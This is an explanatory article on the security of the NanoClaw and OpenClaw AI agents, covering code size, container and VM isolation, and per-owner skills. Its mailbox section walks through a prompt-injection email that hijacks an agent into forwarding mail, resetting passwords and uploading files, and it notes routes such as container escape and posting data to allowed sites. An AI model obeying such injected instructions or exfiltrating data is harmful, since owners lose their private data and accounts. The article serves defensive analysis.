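NanoClaw has grown about tenfold. In February, Cohen put it at around 3,000 lines and wrote that the core was getting smaller. The container company Docker counted 15 core source files in March. By 30 October, NanoClaw's website listed 200 files and about 29,300 lines, with 12 direct dependencies. The counts may not cover the same files, but that alone is very unlikely to explain such a large difference.

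The website still gives "an afternoon" as the time needed to understand the code. Reading 29,300 lines in four hours would mean reading more than 7,000 lines an hour. At 300 lines an hour, it would take about 98 hours, or nearly five working weeks at four hours a day. NanoClaw is still about a seventeenth as long as OpenClaw, and a small company could pay someone to read it, but few individual owners will do so.

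NanoClaw's security page lists no published advisories. That is mildly encouraging, but the project may fix flaws without publishing notices, and reviewers have probably examined it much less than they have examined OpenClaw.

The 29,300-line count excludes most of the software NanoClaw needs to run. Cohen acknowledged in February that NanoClaw relied heavily on Anthropic's Agent SDK, a software kit built around Claude Code, to manage sessions and condense the agent's memory. Owners can now choose OpenAI's Codex instead, but it has about 1.1 million lines, more than twice as many as the half-million-line codebase some may have chosen NanoClaw to avoid.

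How much this matters depends on what the owner wants to protect. The owner relies on Docker, the kernel and the part of NanoClaw that decides which folders to share to keep the agent away from files it hasn't been given. Claude Code or Codex runs inside the container, so a flaw in either doesn't by itself expose those files. The owner also has to rely on the model, the software kit and every add-on if the agent is to handle its own folder and accounts properly. Isolation therefore removes most of the code from the trusted base only for protecting files the agent hasn't been given.

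Even for the first purpose, the base is far larger than NanoClaw. Programs in ordinary containers share one kernel, usually Linux, and an attacker who exploits a flaw in it may be able to break out. Cohen's claim that an agent can't escape its container "regardless of configuration" is therefore too strong. Heiser estimates that Linux has tens of thousands of bugs, though most won't help an attacker escape. He calls containers a workaround for Linux's lack of a clean way to give a program access to one file and nothing else.

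A virtual machine is a stronger barrier because it has its own kernel, so an attacker who breaks that kernel still has to get out of the machine. Docker announced in March that NanoClaw could run inside small virtual machines, and it has also published instructions for running OpenClaw in them. A guide from Agent Sandbox, a project for the server-management system Kubernetes, covers running OpenClaw behind gVisor, which adds another layer of protection for the kernel. Owners can therefore get strong isolation for a large agent without switching to a small one.

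Isolation also depends on which outside connections are allowed. NVIDIA's variant NemoClaw restricts which sites OpenClaw can contact and asks the operator about any new one. But the default list of allowed sites in NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Stack Adds Policy-Based Security Guardrails to an OpenClaw Assistant?* (2026) includes Telegram and GitHub, and a hijacked agent could post stolen data to either.

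### A different program for every owner

NanoClaw's developers keep the core short by leaving out features. To add Telegram, an owner runs a skill, which in NanoClaw means instructions and a working example that a coding agent merges into the owner's copy of the program. "Every person should have exactly the code they need to run their agent," Cohen told VentureBeat.

That is a good answer to the complaint that a small agent does too little. Few people use 20 chat services, and an owner who never adds Slack can't be exposed to flaws in the Slack code. Cohen also argues that owners know exactly what they are running because they review each addition before adding it.

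But somebody has to do that review in every copy. Suppose 10,000 people install a skill that adds 500 lines. One careful reading takes an hour and 40 minutes, so reviewing every merge would take almost 17,000 hours. If everyone ran the same code, a handful of readings would be enough. The coding agent may also fit the example into two copies differently, so a researcher who finds a flaw in one can't be sure that the other has it. When the developers fix the core, each owner has to merge the fix into a program that nobody else has.

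Most of these reviews probably won't happen. According to NanoClaw's website, newcomers don't need to know how to code, but owners need that skill to review a merge. In terms of the many-eyes argument, the method leaves fewer lines to read but spreads the readers over thousands of slightly different programs. People can still review the shared examples and the common core together, which limits the problem.

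Owners can limit an agent's features without each running a unique version of its code. OpenClaw's separate plug-ins let them leave out services they don't use, and everyone who installs the same version of a plug-in has the same code.

### An agent with access to a mailbox

Suppose a laptop owner lets a NanoClaw agent read and send email and shares one folder of invoices with it. The agent needs a key to open the mailbox, but by default a separate program called a vault holds the real key and adds it to the agent's outgoing requests. The owner leaves the other settings unchanged. A stranger then sends an email containing hidden instructions, and the model follows them.

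| What the hijacked agent tries | Result | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Read the tax folder or the owner's login keys | fails | The container doesn't contain them |
| Change NanoClaw's code | fails | The code is read-only |
| Copy the key to the mailbox | fails | The vault keeps it outside the container |
| Forward a year of email to the stranger | works | The vault adds the key to the agent's requests |
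| Reset the owner's password for a shop and open the link | works | The shop sends the link to the mailbox |
| Upload the invoices to a website | works | The network is open by default |

The first three protections are valuable. An agent on a default OpenClaw installation could probably do all six things, because its commands have the owner's full rights. Rekt News, a site about cryptocurrency thefts, reported that a researcher used an email to extract an OpenClaw user's private key in five minutes. If the key was in a file, a container without that file would have prevented the theft.

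The last three attempts succeed even though no code fails. The agent sends email, opens links and connects to websites, all of which the owner has allowed. Neither reading all 29,300 lines of NanoClaw beforehand nor proving that the container works perfectly would have prevented them.

The owner needs what Saltzer and Schroeder called confinement, which lets a program use data but not release it. This is hard when the program's job includes sending messages. If the owner removes the agent's right to send email, it can still put the text of a private message into a web request. Egress lockdown, with a gateway that permits only the mail service and the model provider, closes that route too. The agent can then summarize messages and write drafts for the owner to send. It could no longer quietly send a year of email to a stranger, but it could still give the owner a false summary or a draft with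 a bad link.

Owners who want the agent to send email itself can require it to get their approval for each message. Saltzer and Schroeder compared this kind of arrangement to a bank deposit box that needs two keys. Approval works if the owner reads each message first, which is likely with three messages a day and unlikely with 60. The owner would have fewer to check if the agent could write freely to a few known addresses and needed approval only for the rest.

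### When privileges matter more than size

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) divides the risk of an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Reading the code mainly makes a failure less likely, and limiting the agent's access reduces the damage.

Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of being hijacked in a year and could do $10,000 of damage, an expected loss of $1,000. If careful review halves the chance, the expected loss falls to $500. If the owner instead limits the agent to data worth $500, the expected loss falls to $50, even without review. But some agents need access to the valuable data, and review is worth more to their owners because they can't limit the damage this way.

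Code size matters most when the code has privileges and isn't isolated. This describes all of OpenClaw on its default settings, so Cohen is right to worry about its length. In a virtual machine with one shared folder and tight network rules, most of OpenClaw's half a million lines could fail without exposing anything else on the computer. A 3,000-line agent with access to the owner's full mailbox and an unrestricted network could do more harm.

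Cohen's emphasis has moved in this direction. He now runs NanoCo, which maintains NanoClaw. In September he discussed protecting companies' agents on The Enterprise AI Show. The notes to the episode, *Securing AI Agents in the Enterprise*, list virtual machines, keeping credentials away from the agent, a gateway that enforces rules, and human approval of important decisions. A company could apply all four to an agent of any size.
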